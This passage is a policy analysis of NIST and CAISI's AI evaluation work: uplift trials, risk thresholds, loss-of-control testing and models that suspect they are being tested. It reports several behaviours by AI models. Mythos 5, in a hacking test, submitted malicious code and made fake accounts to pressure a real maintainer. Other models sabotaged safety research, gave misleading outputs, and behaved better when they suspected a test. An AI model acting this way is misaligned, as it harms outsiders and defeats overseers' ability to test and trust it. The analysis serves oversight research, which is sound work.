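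UK AISI works closely with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and defence science agencies to learn about threats. CAISI has a taskforce of federal agencies, but its evaluations are unclassified, and the NSA's classified benchmarks cover only hacking. No public document shows who, if anyone, combines CAISI's access to models with the government's secret knowledge of biological and chemical threats.

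### People, thresholds, speed and independence

The draft on uplift should help with trials, including the expert trials that some developers already run. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.2. Of 16 participants who worked on a problem about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 thought the task would have been impossible in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that the teams' work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Yet no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Estimates of how long work would take without AI are weaker evidence than results from a comparison group that does the work without it, and NIST's guidance could encourage evaluators to use such a group.

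Anthropic decided that these results did not cross its next threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz agreed, but wanted to know what higher number would have crossed it. He disagreed with the company's decision on a separate threshold for automated AI research, citing METR's estimate that AI was already speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes changes to its thresholds for AI research and novel weapons. Developers may have good reasons to revise a threshold, but outsiders can't judge the revision unless the old and new versions both specify what result would cross the threshold.

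CAISI seems able to work fast enough to meet the 30-day limit that Trump's June order sets for a hacking review. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, and NIST reports that CAISI finished its assessment 22 days later, on July 8. The preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 took a week. But both assessments began with models that were already public or about to be, and testing may need to finish earlier than public release. Anthropic has a process for reviewing models before its own staff use them, because a model that sabotages research or escapes could do so inside the company.

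Developers don't pay CAISI, which helps its independence. Private evaluators often work under more restrictive terms. For example, Anthropic could veto or redact METR's review, although Jurkovic and colleagues reported that the company redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. CAISI's problem is its growing closeness to the White House, which NIST guidelines can't solve.

### Loss of control

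A model is out of control when it acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they can't reliably stop it. CAISI's mandate to focus on "demonstrable risks" does not mention this danger, and AI 800-1 covered only deliberate misuse.

Misuse tests measure what a model can do for someone who wants to cause harm. Loss-of-control tests look for harm that nobody asked for. The evaluator has to find out whether the model could escape, hide its actions or sabotage someone's work, and also whether it would. The second question is harder to answer because a model that behaves well in a hundred runs may still misbehave in the next situation, whereas one successful hack is enough to prove that it can hack.

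UK AISI has tested whether models sabotage AI safety research. In one comparison, it found that Mythos Preview continued sabotage about twice as often as Opus 4.6 and was much more likely to produce outputs misleading when compared with its own reasoning. Opus 4.7 did not appear to do either. The institute cautioned that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios and that the models might have recognized the tests.

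The institute also found stronger evidence by accident. It had given Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag challenge with internet access, which was standard in its hacking tests at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI identified the incident in July and found that it caused no real-world harm.

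Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then recreated the test in a simulation to find out why this happened. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers, so this was not just a flaw in one company's training.

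A model that attacks a stranger during a government test is surely a demonstrable risk, so CAISI could test for this behavior under its current mandate. It may already do so privately.

NIST's closest public work is about responding after something goes wrong. More than 400 people from government, industry, universities and elsewhere attended a workshop on May 14, 2026. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces the resulting report, which covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions". Possible next steps include improving evidence collection, sharing information about incidents, and clarifying the responsibilities of developers and users. CAISI has also published guidance on incidents during training and testing. A developer could use this work to respond to an escape, but not to estimate beforehand how likely one is.

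Evaluators could search transcripts for unsanctioned actions the way CAISI has already searched for cheating, but they would first have to agree on what to count. For example, they would have to decide whether to count an agent scanning a server outside the exercise without breaking in. Two institutes that decided differently would report different rates for the same model.

CAISI also needs to review its list of approved websites for hacking tests, because the list was mainly meant to stop agents from looking up answers. If an agent can post code or open accounts on one of those sites, the list might not prevent an attack like the one in the British test.

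In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argues that AI companies moved quickly to contain agents after agents broke out of evaluations that summer, but that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what models can do. Better containment protects outsiders during a test, but it doesn't show whether the next model will try to get out.

### When a model suspects a test

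Evaluation awareness is a particular problem for loss-of-control tests. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will pass them.

On December 2, the British institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026), which includes results from its pre-release testing. In 96% of runs in one test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation of its alignment (whether it behaves as people intend). The figure appears in a Chinese news article on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). In the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) concluded that many of the properties that help people oversee AI agents were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

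A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or acting on it. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) explains that Anthropic tried to measure how this awareness affects the model's choices. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts from a behavioral audit, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the awareness was connected to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. The 43% doesn't contradict the 96%, because the two tests measured different things.

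Neither figure shows how much better or worse the model behaved because of its suspicion. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of this. At least a rough estimate is possible. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research that changed how much a model reasoned about its situation. The model took more covert actions when this reasoning was reduced and fewer when reasoning about being in a test was added, so its apparent safety depended partly on whether it thought someone was testing it.

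The effect can also make a model look less safe. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) finds that it depends on what kind of test the model thinks it is in, and that models are more likely to comply when they think their capabilities are being tested. For example, a model that thinks its hacking skills are being tested might help with a request it would otherwise refuse. The paper recommends reporting these kinds of suspicion separately instead of combining them into one rate.

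Mythos 5 made the opposite mistake in the British hacking test and treated real people as part of an exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to count bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, because the model may not be able to reliably tell a simulation from reality.

Evaluation awareness also occurs in models from outside the biggest companies. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes eight experiments on 37 open models and warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo Research found so much awareness in early versions of Opus 4.6 that it doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

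### Why better statistics do not repair this

Suppose a model takes a forbidden action in 2% of runs when it suspects a test and in 20% when it doesn't. These numbers are invented, apart from the 96%, which here stands for real suspicion:

| Setting | Runs in which the model suspects a test | Runs with a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 96% | 2.7% |
| Real use | 5% | 19.1% |

The 95% margin of error on the 2.7% rate is about one percentage point with 1,000 test runs and about 0.3 points with 10,000. More runs make the estimate of the rate in tests more precise, but the rate in real use is seven times as high. NIST's distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy doesn't help, because more questions of the same kind only add situations that the model recognizes as tests.

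A statistician could separately analyze the runs in which the AI did not suspect a test. In the example, these would make up 40 of the 1,000 runs, and eight of the 40 would include a forbidden action. That gives the correct rate of 20%, with a 95% Wilson interval from about 10% to 35%. A mixed model like the one in AI 800-3 could do something similar by adding a term for suspicion.

But this works only if the evaluator knows which runs belong in which group. Researchers who examined Mythos's internals found it recognizing tests and changing its behavior without any trace in its written reasoning, according to *where we are on evaluation awareness*. Sorting runs by what the model wrote would put some of those runs in the wrong group. The runs in which the model doesn't suspect a test may also be the ones with no tempting opportunity to misbehave, and so provide little evidence about the dangerous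 cases.

Evaluators therefore need better evidence more urgently than better formulas. They can make tests more like real use, make the model more or less likely to detect that it is being tested and measure how its behavior changes, study its internal activity, and compare test results with records of what it does after release. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* recommends preserving models' readable reasoning, since much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from it. The paper also warns that developers have used Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to help debug the systems that evaluated them, which would give a misaligned model a chance to tamper with its own test.

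NIST could start with a reporting standard. Evaluators would report how they detected a model's suspicion that it was being tested, how often they found it, what kind of test the model suspected, and how much its behavior changed when they altered that suspicion. None of this requires secret information or a decision about how much risk is acceptable.

### Three defenses of NIST's approach

In NIST's defense, every risk test depends on general measurement science. The British result of nine incidents in 43 runs has a 95% Wilson interval from 11% to 35%, so a model with five incidents in 43 runs would not clearly be safer. Evaluators who don't calculate such intervals will mistake chance variation for real differences between models. CAISI's work on cheating is just as relevant, because AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability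 evaluations. Other governments have also built on AI 800-2.

That is a good reason for NIST to have started with benchmarks and error bars, but it doesn't explain the gap on evaluation awareness. Whether a test predicts behavior outside the test is one of the oldest questions in measurement science, and CAISI still lists it as an open question.

The case against having a standards body set risk limits is also strong. How much danger the public should accept is a political decision, and NIST is not a regulator and does not answer to voters.

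But NIST could help others set limits without choosing the numbers. The EU's Code of Practice requires developers to allow for uncertainty in the tests by including safety margins when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The Princeton researchers who commented on AI 800-2 pointed to aviation, where a system must meet reliability targets that depend on how serious a failure would be. NIST could publish a method for writing thresholds in which a developer specifies, before testing, what result would trigger action, what margin it allows for a weak test, and who decides. Mowshowitz could then check Anthropic's biology decision against a number. The argument about limits doesn't apply to loss-of-control tests, because NIST can measure how often a model attacks outsiders without deciding what rate is acceptable.

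The last defense is that classified testing may cover the gaps. This is plausible for hacking, because the NSA has classified benchmarks, knowledge of real attackers and a review process for new models. The public would not necessarily hear if the NSA also checked whether models try to escape. Outsiders cannot rule out that CAISI or an intelligence agency tests for loss of control and evaluation awareness.

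There are still reasons to doubt that secret work fills these gaps. The June order requires agencies to assess models' hacking abilities, which is different from testing what they do when nobody has asked them to attack. The administration's public answer to AI systems that escape their developers' control is the voluntary safety pact. Secret tests also can't help other evaluators improve their methods, which was the purpose of an evaluations ecosystem. UK AISI works closely with Britain's security agencies but has still published its sabotage results, trends in monitoring and an account of its own failed test.
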